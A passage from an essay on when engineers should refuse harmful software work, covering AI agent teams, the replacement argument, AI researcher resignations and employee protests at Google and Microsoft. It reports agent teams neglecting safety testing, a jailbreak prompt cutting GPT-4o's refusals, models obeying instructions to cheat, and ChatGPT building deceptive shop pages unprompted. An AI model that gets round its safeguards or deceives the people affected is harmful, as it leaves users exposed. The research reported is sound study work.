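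Teams of AI agents can also become less careful when they divide work. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same software tasks to single agents and to teams of one manager and eight coders, all running Anthropic's Claude models. One task was to write a program that chose which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on a budget too small to treat nearly everyone who had it. With the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for a single agent's, though the same model's gap in safety scores on a news-recommendation task was only 3 points. On the sepsis task, the teams tested the complete program less often, found harm less often and were less likely to try to fix it. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap across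 all the models. Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, and on the sepsis task neither did telling every coder that it was responsible for safety. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, helped more. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with the manager's written safety requirements for the whole system.

### Naming an owner

A company can do something similar with people by naming an owner for each feature's possible harm. The owner would answer for what the finished feature does to users, see how its parts fit together, and have the power to stop its release. An owner of the retailer's tracker would have had to read the four tickets together, and the engineer who wrote the nightly copy would have known whom to ask about the partner. Executives who wanted the tracker could still appoint someone who would approve it without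 scrutiny, but that person would find it hard to claim afterwards that nobody had decided.

The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Falk and colleagues recommend that organisations attribute responsibility to individuals, but their experiments compared people deciding alone with people deciding in groups, and no group had a named owner. In *Programmers Prefer Individually Assigned Tasks vs. Shared Responsibility*, Krylova, Pasynkov and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 120 programmers on which they would start first, a task assigned to them personally or one they shared with their team. About 60% leaned towards the personal task. Many of the respondents were the researchers' own contacts, and the survey covered ordinary work, so it is weak evidence about harmful work. Srinivasan and colleagues tested the effect of naming a lead, but they used AI agents, which have no salary or career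 to protect. No one seems to have tested whether naming an owner leads a software company to build fewer harmful features.

Making one person responsible for harm could backfire. Milgram's experimenter told participants that he was responsible, and many of them carried on. An engineer who knows that a colleague is responsible for the harm may also stop thinking about it. Widder and Nafus expect that defining each person's ethical duties more precisely would free developers from considering anything beyond their own tasks. The job could also go to a contractor, as the ethics paperwork did, and a contractor couldn't delay a release.

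To avoid this, a company could adapt the proposal in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* for dividing responsibility between organisations that supply and use AI. The organisation using the system would remain primarily responsible, but its suppliers would also answer for risks according to what they contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. Inside a company, the feature's owner would answer for the whole feature, and each engineer would also answer for the harm she knew about and could have stopped. For this to be fair, the company would have to tell each engineer what her task is for.

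## "Someone else will build it": when refusing makes a difference

Even an engineer who knows what her task is for may be persuaded by the replacement argument. In full, it goes like this:

1. If she refuses, someone else will build the feature.
2. That person's version will do the same harm as hers.
3. Her refusal therefore protects nobody.
4. Refusing could cost her a good deal, perhaps her job.
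5. She should therefore build it.

Companies often find someone else, as one did when a respondent in Widder and colleagues' study turned down a contract on ethical grounds. But a substitute takes time to find, may cost more and may do the work differently, so the harm may differ. The "someone else will build it" argument also assumes that preventing harm is the only good reason to refuse, which some philosophers dispute.

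### What a refusal can change

A refusal usually causes some delay even if the engineer is easy to replace. Her manager has to persuade someone else, who then has to read the code and learn what the feature should do. Delay matters most when the project has a deadline or an impatient client. For example, the client who wanted software to watch garment workers gave up after repeated delays.

Refusals can also make harmful work more expensive. *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024) mentions research by Schneider, Brun and Weber that found higher wages for morally questionable tasks. Higher wages could make a marginal project unprofitable. But the research also found that workers sorted themselves between tasks. If those who mind least take the better-paid work, a company that pays enough could end up with a team in which nobody objects.

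If few people can do the work, the company may have to settle for a worse version or none at all. This gives a specialist in facial recognition more influence than a web developer, since many people can add three screens of offers to a cancellation page. But a worse version isn't always less harmful, since a badly made tracker could leak the locations it collects.

A manager who hears an open refusal also learns that someone who understands the feature expects it to hurt people. He may then reconsider, as the hospital managers did when an engineer told them to "write me up or fire me". An engineer who instead claims to be too busy causes the same delay, but her manager doesn't learn about the harm she expects. Colleagues who hear about an open refusal may also find it easier to object.

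### Putting numbers on delay and cancellation

Suppose the three screens of offers would cost customers $50,000 a month in subscriptions they meant to cancel, and the company will replace the whole page in 24 months. The total harm is $1.2 million. If an engineer refuses, the company may drop the idea, which prevents all of it. Otherwise a colleague builds the page later, and customers are spared for as long as the delay lasts:

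*expected harm prevented = chance of cancellation × total harm + (1 − chance of cancellation) × monthly harm × months of delay*

| | Engineer is hard to replace | Engineer is easy to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of cancellation | 5% | 0.5% |
| Delay otherwise | 1 month | 1 week |
| Harm prevented through cancellation | $60,000 | $6,000 |
| Harm prevented through delay | $47,500 | $12,400 |
| Expected harm prevented | $107,500 | $18,400 |

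In the earlier example of job pressure, refusing had an expected cost of $8,000 for the senior engineer and $40,000 for the junior one. Suppose both value a customer's dollar as much as their own. If they are hard to replace, both should refuse. If they are easy to replace, only the senior engineer should, because the junior one would lose more than the customers gained. These probabilities are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how often a refusal leads a software company to cancel a feature. But even a refusal that only delays a feature by a week has some value when the feature affects many people.

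The delay helps customers here only because the page has a fixed end date. If the page ran for 24 months regardless of when it started, a delay would only postpone the harm, and the totals would fall to $60,000 and $6,000.

Refusing can also increase the harm if the substitute builds a worse version. Suppose the engineer who is hard to replace would have made the "No thanks" button easy to find, while her replacement's version costs customers 10% more, or $55,000 a month. Customers would lose $1.265 million over the 23 months left after the delay. With the 5% chance of cancellation, the expected loss is about $1.202 million, slightly more than if she had built the page herself.

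### George the chemist and the stolen beans

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known example of a job that someone less scrupulous would take in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George has a doctorate in chemistry but no job, and he has small children and poor health. An older chemist can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The older chemist says that the research will continue anyway, and that if George refuses, the post will go to someone without his scruples who would probably pursue the work with more zeal.

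Utilitarians hold that people should do whatever has the best consequences, which means George should take the job, because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams rejected the idea that a person is as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does himself. If the other chemist pursues the research zealously, that is primarily the other chemist's doing. Williams also thought that a person's deepest commitments are part of who he is. He argued that requiring George to set them aside whenever other people's plans change which action has the best consequences is an attack on George's integrity.

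Jonathan Glover was more sympathetic to judging actions by their consequences, but he thought people often miscount them. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), he imagines a hundred bandits raiding a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit takes one villager's lunch, each plainly harms someone. If each instead takes one bean from every bowl, no villager can notice any one bandit's theft, but the whole village goes hungry. Glover argued that each bandit's contribution still counts as a share of the harm, even though nobody could perceive it.

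Many harmful features do a little harm to each of many people, like taking one bean from every bowl. An extra screen that wastes ten seconds of a million customers' time wastes about 2,800 hours, and by Glover's argument the engineer who adds it can't count this as nothing. But the argument doesn't answer the older chemist, because the customers lose the same hours if a colleague adds the screen. An engineer who cares only about consequences then has to look for other effects of refusing, such as delay or the example she sets.

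Williams gives her a reason to refuse even if refusing prevents nothing. It is most convincing for work she opposes on principle, as George opposes the weapons, and much less convincing for a tedious cancellation page. Acting on it would also be hard for someone in George's position, because his family would bear some of the consequences.

### When people use the excuse

Experiments suggest that people sometimes think like Williams and sometimes like the older chemist. Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, studied whether people take money more readily when someone else would otherwise take it. *Morals & Markets*, a student paper by Schulz (2018), describes the games in an earlier version of the research. In one game, a player could either take some money or leave it and trigger a charitable donation worth three times as much. In another version, other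 players could take the money if the first one left it. This made no significant difference to how often people took the money, and the players agreed that taking it was inappropriate. The researchers got the same result when up to three players in turn could take money from a fourth.

The excuse did affect behavior in a game where one player proposed how to split a sum and up to three others decided in turn whether to accept. If they all rejected the offer, nobody got anything. Players accepted unfair offers more often when others could accept in their place, and there was no shared view that accepting was wrong. Bartling (2015), in *Social Norms and the Replacement Logic*, suggested that people focus on their own conduct when a clear norm condemns an act, and on the outcome otherwise.

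In the abstract of their 2017 working paper, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, Bartling and Özdemir stated flatly that people do not use the excuse that someone else will do it when a norm condemns the selfish act. In 2023 they wrote only that their data were consistent with the possibility that a clear norm can limit the excuse's effect. They were right to soften the claim, because a difference can be real without being statistically significant.

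In a market experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, people disapproved of selfish trades but made them anyway. The researchers put 300 people into groups of five buyers and five sellers. Each trade earned the buyer and seller some money but cancelled a €1.50 donation for measles vaccines. The first trades in each market gave the pair €3.80 to share, and the last gave only €0.20. The groups differed in how much each person could trade.

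| Rule | Trades made, as a share of what purely selfish traders would make | People who tried to make the least profitable trades |
|---|---|---|
| One trade each, five in total | 75.5% | 16% |
| Three trades each, 15 in total | 78.3% | 32% |
| Up to 15 trades each, 15 in total | 99% | 83% |

When each person could make only one or three trades, anyone who held back reduced the number of possible trades, but when everyone could make up to 15, someone else could always step in. All the markets had ten traders, so the sharp rise in the 15-trade market came from how easily people could replace one another, not from how many there were. Only 9% of the people in that market would cancel a donation for €0.20 when they decided alone.

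The traders' moral views barely differed between the markets. Under all three rules, they on average rated cancelling a donation for €1 as "somewhat socially inappropriate" at best. People traded much more under the last rule even though they still considered it inappropriate. They thought trading was slightly more acceptable than making the same choice alone, but this can't explain the increase.

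To test whether a few ruthless traders had done most of the damage, the researchers formed groups of people who all cared about the charity to a similar, middling degree. These groups still made 99.8% of the possible trades. Expectations about other people mattered more. In a later experiment, the researchers showed some traders a past session in which many people had tried to make a late, unprofitable trade, and showed others a session in which nobody had. Among those who moved first, 70% of the traders who had seen many people try to make the trade tried it themselves, compared with 44% of those who had seen nobody try.

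One weakness is that the traders' estimates of how many others would trade didn't correlate with their answers when researchers asked directly whether they were pivotal. The traders may have found the direct question too hard. But they changed their behaviour after seeing a past session, which is good evidence that expecting to be replaced makes people more willing to do harm. It seemed to have the same effect in the groups of eight that decided whether to save mice.

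The two studies are consistent if people follow a norm only until they are convinced that others will break it. In Bartling and Özdemir's games, only a few people decided in turn, so a player who left the money could hope the next one would too. In the market, ten people watched trade after trade go through, and anyone who held back could see that doing so achieved nothing. The market setting may also matter. Abellan, in *If I don't buy it, someone else will*, points out that most research on the replacement argument had taken place outside markets. No experiment seems to have separated these explanations.

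Just hearing the argument may also weaken people's resolve. In *Excuse My Behavior*, Danzer and Holzmann (2025) asked 2,414 people in Germany to choose between cheaper products and ones with lower carbon emissions, such as an €85 flight and a €110 train ride from Munich to Paris. For a randomly selected fifth of them, the researchers carried out one choice by either paying them the money saved or donating to a project that reduces emissions. People were more likely to choose the option with higher emissions after reading that someone else might take the flight if they didn't, and reading that the seat might otherwise stay empty had a stronger effect. These results are preliminary, and booking a flight is very different from writing spyware. But an engineer may well hear both excuses at work, the second when her manager points out that the team has already built half of the feature.

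If a manager tells an engineer that someone else will build the feature, she can ask who. If he can't name anyone who could finish on time, her refusal will probably cause a delay. His claim may also be true only because engineers believe it. Suppose five engineers could each build a tracker, and each would refuse if she expected the others to refuse. All five might still be willing to build it because each expects the others to comply.

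### Whether to leave an AI company

Some researchers at leading AI companies think their employers are endangering everyone, and have to decide whether leaving would help. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 9 September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) and of "gambling with our lives". He left two months before his shares would have vested, according to *Good people refuse to do bad things*, a post on an engineer's blog (Antonin, 2026). Digital Market Reports reported that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed.

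On 8 October, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio appealed to others to follow. His *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) addresses the researchers he trained and those who built on his work. He grants that they have real reasons to stay, including far more information and resources than the public has. But he thinks safety work inside the companies isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the goal of releasing the next model.

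A common reply is that less careful people would take their places, as the older chemist told George. Companies make a similar argument about themselves. In *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* ("Why are top AI researchers deserting their own companies?"), a Chinese commentary on interviews with eight former AI company employees, 不懂经 (2026) writes that OpenAI and Anthropic each justify their speed by calling their competitors more dangerous. Bengio writes that each American company claims to be the only one that would use the technology morally. At most one can be right, and he thinks none is prepared to build AI safely.

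A researcher can't consistently believe both that she is replaceable and that her leaving would make things worse. If her replacement would do exactly the same work, the company loses nothing when she leaves. If her replacement would be less careful, she makes a difference by staying, and has to ask whether she could make a bigger one elsewhere.

Whether refusing makes a difference depends heavily on the engineer's job. Coxon worked on making models more capable, so when he left, the company lost someone who was helping it develop them faster. The departure of a safety researcher could remove a safeguard. Reuters reported that in September OpenAI shelved a model that had fallen short in its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. That decision required people to run the tests and someone with authority to act on the results.

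A safety researcher can also take her skills elsewhere. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Benton (2026) argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety. If he is right, even an excellent safety researcher can have only a limited effect inside one of them. Bengio openly hopes that people will join groups such as LawZero, a non-profit to which Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million. He founded LawZero, so his appeal is partly a recruitment pitch.

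Coxon's resignation also informed many people besides his managers. Antonin reports that Coxon's announcement was viewed more than 115 million times. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and stayed in his job. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, thinks that support from people still at the company set this resignation apart from earlier ones. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, describe a surge of public attention, but credit it partly to calls for a slowdown from the companies' own chief executives. It's hard to tell how much one researcher achieved, and a tenth resignation would probably attract less notice than the first.

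The case for leaving looks stronger for researchers who make models more capable than for safety staff who can stop a release. But those who stay have to use their influence. Coxon told *Time* that many of his colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and kept quiet. Some former employees in 不懂经's account complained that leaders listened carefully, promised to change and then did nothing. A researcher who stays because her replacement would be less careful ought to be able to name something she has changed.

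### When the substitute is a coding agent

Coding agents make refusal less effective because a manager with some technical skill can hand a refused ticket to one within minutes. If the cancellation page had only a 0.5% chance of being dropped and a refusal delayed it by one day, refusing would prevent about $7,700 of expected harm, slightly less than the $8,000 it would cost even the senior engineer.

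Agents also reduce the number of people who have to agree. If each of the four engineers behind the retailer's tracker had an independent 10% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one would refuse was 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. A single engineer directing an agent would refuse only 10% of the time. But she would see all four parts and would almost certainly understand what they were for. Her chance of refusing would have to more than triple to make up for the three missing colleagues.

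The agent could also refuse, as Anthropic argues in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Anthropic reasons that people trying to seize power illegitimately have needed soldiers, officials and employees to cooperate, and that AI could make this cooperation unnecessary. It therefore wants Claude to refuse to help with such attempts, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. This would restore some of the protection that reluctant people provide, but it also gives the company that trains the model much say over what its customers can build.

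Refusal rates varied widely in tests on earlier models. Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024), in *AgentHarm*, gave agents variations on 110 openly malicious tasks, including fraud and harassment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused about 85% of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o about half, and Mistral Large 2 about 1%. A prompt written to get around the safeguards cut GPT-4o's refusals to about 14%. A manager whose first model refuses can therefore reword the request or try another model, just as they could give the work to another engineer.

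In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) compared how AI models and people carried out someone else's instructions in tasks where lying earned money, such as reporting dice rolls. When told to cheat as much as possible, the models usually obeyed, while fewer than half of the people did.

Lawful but harmful features are harder for a model to recognise, because a request for one may sound like ordinary business. In *Create a Fear of Missing Out* (2025), Krauß, McGill and colleagues had 20 people use ChatGPT to build pages for an imaginary online shop and then improve them with neutral requests, such as asking it to make a sale more likely. All 20 pages had at least one deceptive feature, and the average was five. The model gave no warnings, and only four participants expressed concern.

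Companies have since replaced all of these models, and newer ones may behave differently. But a model can object only to what it can see. An agent that receives only one of the tracker's four tickets has no more reason to refuse than an engineer who receives the same ticket. If it can read all four and the privacy notice, it could work out what the four tickets together would build, and the engineer directing it could ask it to check.

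## What changes when colleagues refuse too

If several engineers would each refuse to build a feature as long as the others did, somebody has to go first. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo measured how much that helps in a 2017 experiment involving 600 students at the University of Palermo. The experimenter asked students to write a message luring other students into a dangerous study, the same request that most of the Dutch students had obeyed. Only 21% refused when they were alone with the experimenter, compared with 76% when two other students objected and refused in front of them.

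Group resistance has been less effective against companies than against a single experimenter. About 4,000 Google employees helped end the company's part in a military project in 2018, but later campaigns at Google and Microsoft have mostly failed, and dozens of participants lost their jobs.

### Six versions of one request

The experimenter in Palermo was formal and stern, and he made himself easy to dislike. He said that everyone in his last study had panicked during 24 hours of sensory deprivation, that some had hallucinated, and that he had carried on when people asked him to stop. Now he wanted to isolate students for 72 hours. He admitted his career mattered more to him than their safety. Each version of the experiment had 100 students.

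| Version | What was different | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined request | Students read a description and predicted what they would do | 86% |
| Dissenters in the room | Two actors posing as students objected and refused to write | 76% |
| Second request | The experimenter also wanted the student to attend a series of long meetings | 59% |
| Earlier refusal | The student had just refused to help a professor frame a colleague | 42% |
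| Dissenters heard about | The experimenter mentioned that others, including the previous student, had refused | 26% |
| Alone (the baseline) | Nothing | 21% |

Hearing about dissenters raised refusal by only five points. With 100 students in each group, a gap that small could easily be chance, and the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 17. Having two dissenters in the room raised refusal by 55 points, and even the low end of the margin of error is above 40.

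Those two versions differed in more than the dissenters' presence. The actors gave reasons, and one of them handed back her payment. They also sat beside the participant during the writing time, so anyone who wrote the message had to do it in front of them. In the other version, the experimenter delivered the news without giving any reasons, and the participant then sat alone at the computer. The experiment can't show whether company, arguments or embarrassment had the largest effect.

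Some of the refusals had little to do with conscience. Two students said they would have written the message if the two women hadn't objected. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo suspect that such students were following the majority, which opposed the experimenter. They suggest an experiment in which one person dissents among four or five who obey. Its result would be more useful to engineers, since the first objector on a team is usually outnumbered. Milgram's version with defiant peers also had two of them, so it doesn't show the effect of a single dissenter.

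Whether the students refused depended more on whether others in the room refused than on their own attitudes. Those who scored lower on a questionnaire about submission to authority and convention refused more often. In the researchers' model, the odds of refusing were about nine times as high at the bottom of the questionnaire's 56-point scale as at the top. Having two dissenters in the room multiplied the odds by more than 12.

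The second request led students to refuse out of self-interest. One student thought the research was valuable and refused only to avoid the meetings. If a manager wants a tracker finished over a holiday weekend, engineers may likewise refuse for reasons unrelated to tracking, but their refusals still delay it. The refusal rate for students who had already refused the professor is slightly inflated because the researchers excluded five who agreed to help him. If those five had been counted and had all obeyed the experimenter, the rate would have been 40%.

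A planning meeting in which two teammates say they won't take a ticket resembles the version of the study with dissenters in the room. An engineer who reads about a protest at another office is more like the students who only heard about a refusal. An open letter falls somewhere between the two, since it gives reasons and often names, but nobody has to comply in front of the people who signed it. The students had no salaries at stake, and an employer can remove dissenters from the room, so the 55-point rise is probably larger than a company's staff would show.

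### Google in 2018

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, partly to help choose targets. Many Google employees learned from the news that their company was working on it. Roughly 4,000 of them signed a petition, according to IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed*, and several resigned. Their letter asked Google to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither it nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology", as quoted in In These Times' *AI's Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*.

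Google's leaders resisted at first and then gave up the work, though they conceded less than the letter had demanded. They let the contract run out instead of cancelling it. They also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms, rather than all warfare technology. Later that year, Google dropped its bid for a $10 billion military contract.

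A much smaller group had already refused a specific task. To compete for certain military contracts, Google needed an "air gap", a security feature that keeps sensitive data on computers physically cut off from others. According to press reports from June 2018, nine engineers in its cloud division declined to build it, and a senior executive then postponed the feature.

The nine engineers could withhold work that the company needed, and that was enough to get a delay. Most of those who signed the Maven letter weren't working on Maven, so they were escalating rather than refusing, and they could only threaten to withhold their work on other projects. It took thousands of them to get a concession.

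### Dismissals over Israeli contracts

The next large dispute was over Project Nimbus, a contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. In April 2024, employees held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. Google kept the contract. It dismissed 28 people the day after the sit-ins and, by the protesters' count, about 50 in all. Google said each had taken part in disruptive activity, which some denied.

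That May, nearly 200 staff at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, tried a quieter method. They signed a letter asking Google to investigate whether military customers were using DeepMind's technology and to set up a new governance body. Google told TIME that the Nimbus contract was "not directed at highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads" relevant to weapons or intelligence. One signatory found this statement too vague to be informative. TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts* reported that Google had taken no decisive action.

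Microsoft also fired protesters. Hossam Nasr worked on Azure, its cloud service, and told In These Times that he hadn't known the Israeli military used it. He helped found the campaign No Azure for Apartheid and organised a vigil on Microsoft's campus in October 2024. The company fired him by phone the next day. It fired more people in 2025, after protesters interrupted company events and occupied its president's office.

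In August 2025, *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft investigated and withdrew some services from the unit the following month. The company credited the newspaper's reporting, but the protesters may deserve some of the credit, since they had been drawing attention to the contracts for over a year. Their dismissed colleagues did not get their jobs back.

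Employers and protesters sometimes disagree about whether a dismissal happened. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre describes a legal claim by an AI engineer in Britain who had leafleted colleagues, asked them "Is your paycheck worth this?" and urged them to join a union. He says Google laid him off. Google concluded after meetings with him that he had resigned, and a DeepMind spokesperson said his account "does not accurately reflect the facts".

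### The Pentagon agreement of 2026

In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that the agreement says the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told her that the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to respect these limits. Google can't veto lawful uses, and it must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

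Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, had spent two months trying to prevent the agreement. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes an internal campaign in unusual detail, though it is one participant's version. Turner covers private conversations only briefly and warns readers that they can't verify what he says about them.

Turner began in January with a different aim, to stop Google from supplying American immigration agencies. He thought another petition would be useless because Google had already ignored a large one on the same subject. He doubted that executives would care if 100 research engineers quit, but thought a few people who were very hard to replace might matter to the business. He settled on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project. In 2018, Dean had signed a public pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons.

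As the Pentagon pressed AI companies for unrestricted terms, Turner worked to make sure Dean wouldn't have to act alone. He criticised the terms in a discussion channel for DeepMind staff, where one post drew more than 125 heart reactions. He then wrote privately to the people who had reacted. About 250 employees signed a petition asking Dean to do everything in his power to stop a deal that crossed their red lines. Several senior employees indicated that they would take a stand with Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, if Dean did.

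After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk", which threatened its business with military contractors. Anthropic sued, and Dean signed a legal brief supporting it. But Turner believes Dean never threatened to resign over Google's own deal, because he thinks such a threat would probably have won at least one binding limit. Turner is guessing, since Google might have heard the threat and signed anyway. If he is right, the senior employees who were waiting for Dean never had to decide. Dean left in August to found a company, and no public evidence connects his departure with the Pentagon.

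Turner also offered Google an alternative, a 25-page framework he wrote on his vacation days, with proposed contract terms and a seven-person review body. It would have allowed uses such as missile defence, required human control over targeting, and banned AI profiling of people who weren't already under investigation. He sent it to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. By Turner's account, they never gave him an assessment.

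Meanwhile, senior managers kept assuring him that Google wouldn't sign. People seldom threaten to quit over a deal they don't expect, so such reassurance can weaken a protest even when it is sincere, as it may have been here.

As the talks neared their end, more than 600 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse all classified work. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes their warning that AI systems "can centralize power" and make mistakes. About 20 directors and vice-presidents signed openly. Google signed the agreement anyway, and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military. By early May the letter had about a thousand signatures.

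Some of the objectors left, including Turner, who had no other job to go to. Collins (2026), in *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*, reported in June that a Google director had resigned over the military contracts. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, took longer to leave. She joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power more efficiently through electrical grids, and began to doubt the company when she learned about Nimbus. The day after Google's Pentagon agreement became public, she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday. She resigned in October with a letter urging her colleagues to "stay human" (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

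Hassabis has defended working with the military in general terms. In an interview that Turner quotes, he said that the world had become much more dangerous and that Google needed to work with governments. He also said that the company's principles had not changed, because the benefits had always had to outweigh the risks substantially. Turner points out that Hassabis himself co-wrote the February 2025 announcement that removed the bans on weapons and surveillance. Turner's argument is stronger, because employees can tell in advance from a list of forbidden uses what the company won't do. If the company only promises to weigh benefits against risks, they can't know until someone has done the weighing.

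### Comparing the campaigns

OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon in 2026, about two months before Google did. Some employees dissented, at least one senior employee resigned, and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it.

| Campaign | Size | Demand | Leverage | Employer's response | Result |
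|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 signatures, several resignations | Cancel the project, never build warfare technology | Scarce staff, publicity | Resisted, then gave way | Contract lapsed; ban on weapons work until 2025 |
| Google, air gap, 2018 | Nine engineers | Not to build the feature | Their own labour | Postponed the feature | Delay |
| Google, Nimbus, 2024 | Sit-ins at two offices | End the Israeli contract | Disruption, publicity | About 50 dismissals | Contract continued |
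| DeepMind letter, 2024 | Nearly 200 signatures | Investigate military use, create a governance body | Scarce staff | Defended the contract | No decisive action |
| Microsoft, 2024–25 | A small, persistent group | End work for Israel's military | Disruption, publicity | Dismissals | Some services withdrawn from one unit after a press investigation |
| OpenAI, Pentagon, 2026 | Staff dissent, at least one senior resignation | Firmer limits on use | Customers leaving | Apology | Promise to renegotiate parts |
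| Google, Pentagon, 2026 | 600 to 1,000 signatures, some resignations | Refuse classified work | A few scarce researchers | Defended military work | Agreement signed |

The number of people who object doesn't explain the results on its own, since a thousand signatures achieved less than nine engineers did. But the 2018 Maven petition was far larger than the 2026 letter, especially relative to the size of the company. Google's parent, Alphabet, had about 85,000 employees in early 2018 and about 190,000 at the end of 2025, so nearly 5% of the workforce signed the Maven petition and at most about 0.5% signed the 2026 letter.

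### Why 2018 was different

Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that cost-cutting and layoffs have weakened employees' leverage. A DeepMind researcher said much the same about automation. The fall in hiring since 2022 fits this timing. But these pressures explain the position of ordinary engineers better than that of the people Turner was counting on. Pichai tried over several meetings to persuade Dean and the colleagues leaving with him to stay, so a weak job market can hardly have made Dean dispensable.

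Fear of layoffs hasn't stopped Google's workers from signing petitions either. In July 2026, union leaders delivered a petition demanding protection against layoffs with 4,500 signatures, more than were gathered against Maven, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). The comparison is imperfect because many people who want to keep their own jobs have no objection to military work. Still, it suggests that fewer people signed the Pentagon letter for some reason besides fear.

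Politics had also changed. Google risked losing a customer if it walked away from Maven in 2018, but by the time of its 2026 agreement, the Pentagon had just threatened a competitor's whole business for refusing the same terms. Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who used to work at Google, speculated in 2025 that the company dropped its weapons pledge because it feared being treated badly by the Trump administration, though he said he had no inside information. Fear of the administration is a persuasive explanation for the Pentagon agreement, but it can't explain the Nimbus dismissals, which took place nine months before that administration took office.

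Google could still turn down some military work despite political pressure. In February 2026, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, after its entry had been selected. Turner cites a Bloomberg report that the decision followed an internal ethics review, although Google's official reason was a lack of resources. But political pressure probably made it much harder to refuse general terms that the Pentagon was demanding from the whole industry.

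By May 2026, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted similar terms, which let Google argue, in a company's version of the replacement argument, that its refusal would change little. But rivals were also willing in 2018, when Amazon and Microsoft stayed in the contest for the $10 billion contract that Google abandoned. The difference seems to be the penalty for refusing terms that rivals accept, so competition probably mattered mainly because of the politics.

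Managers had also learned from Maven. Laura Nolan says that Google afterwards shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. The DeepMind researcher told Fortune that many colleagues didn't know about the Pentagon agreement because Google never clearly announced it. Turner found out from a group chat at 11:45 at night. In 2018, staff had months to gather signatures against a contract that was already running, but in 2026 most of them heard about the agreement only when it was nearly complete. An employee who doesn't know that colleagues object is in much the same position as the Palermo students who sat alone.

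Another, simpler difference is what the staff could withhold. Google needed engineers to build the air gap, and Maven was a specific project with its own team, but the 2026 agreement covered models that already existed. Liguori's sick-out deprived Google of work on electrical grids, which the Pentagon hadn't asked for. To withhold what the Pentagon wanted, DeepMind's researchers would have had to stop improving Gemini, which would have meant giving up most of their work. If the government asks for changes to the safety filters, though, some engineers will have to make them, and they could refuse as the nine did.

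Seven campaigns are too few to separate these explanations, since the job market, the politics and managers' attitudes all changed over the same years. Still, the job market and the administration probably don't explain everything, since OpenAI faced both and still promised changes, perhaps because customers were leaving. Most of the difference within Google seems to come from firmer management and from employees having no task they could refuse to do, though political pressure also seems to have made concessions harder in 2026. The weaker job market probably did more to discourage ordinary engineers from joining in than to change executives' decisions.

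The 2018 protest may also have slowed, but did not stop, a negotiation eight years later. *The New York Times*, which Turner quotes, reported in March 2026 that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven. The legal brief that Dean and others signed added to their doubts.

### Unions and an agreed right to opt out

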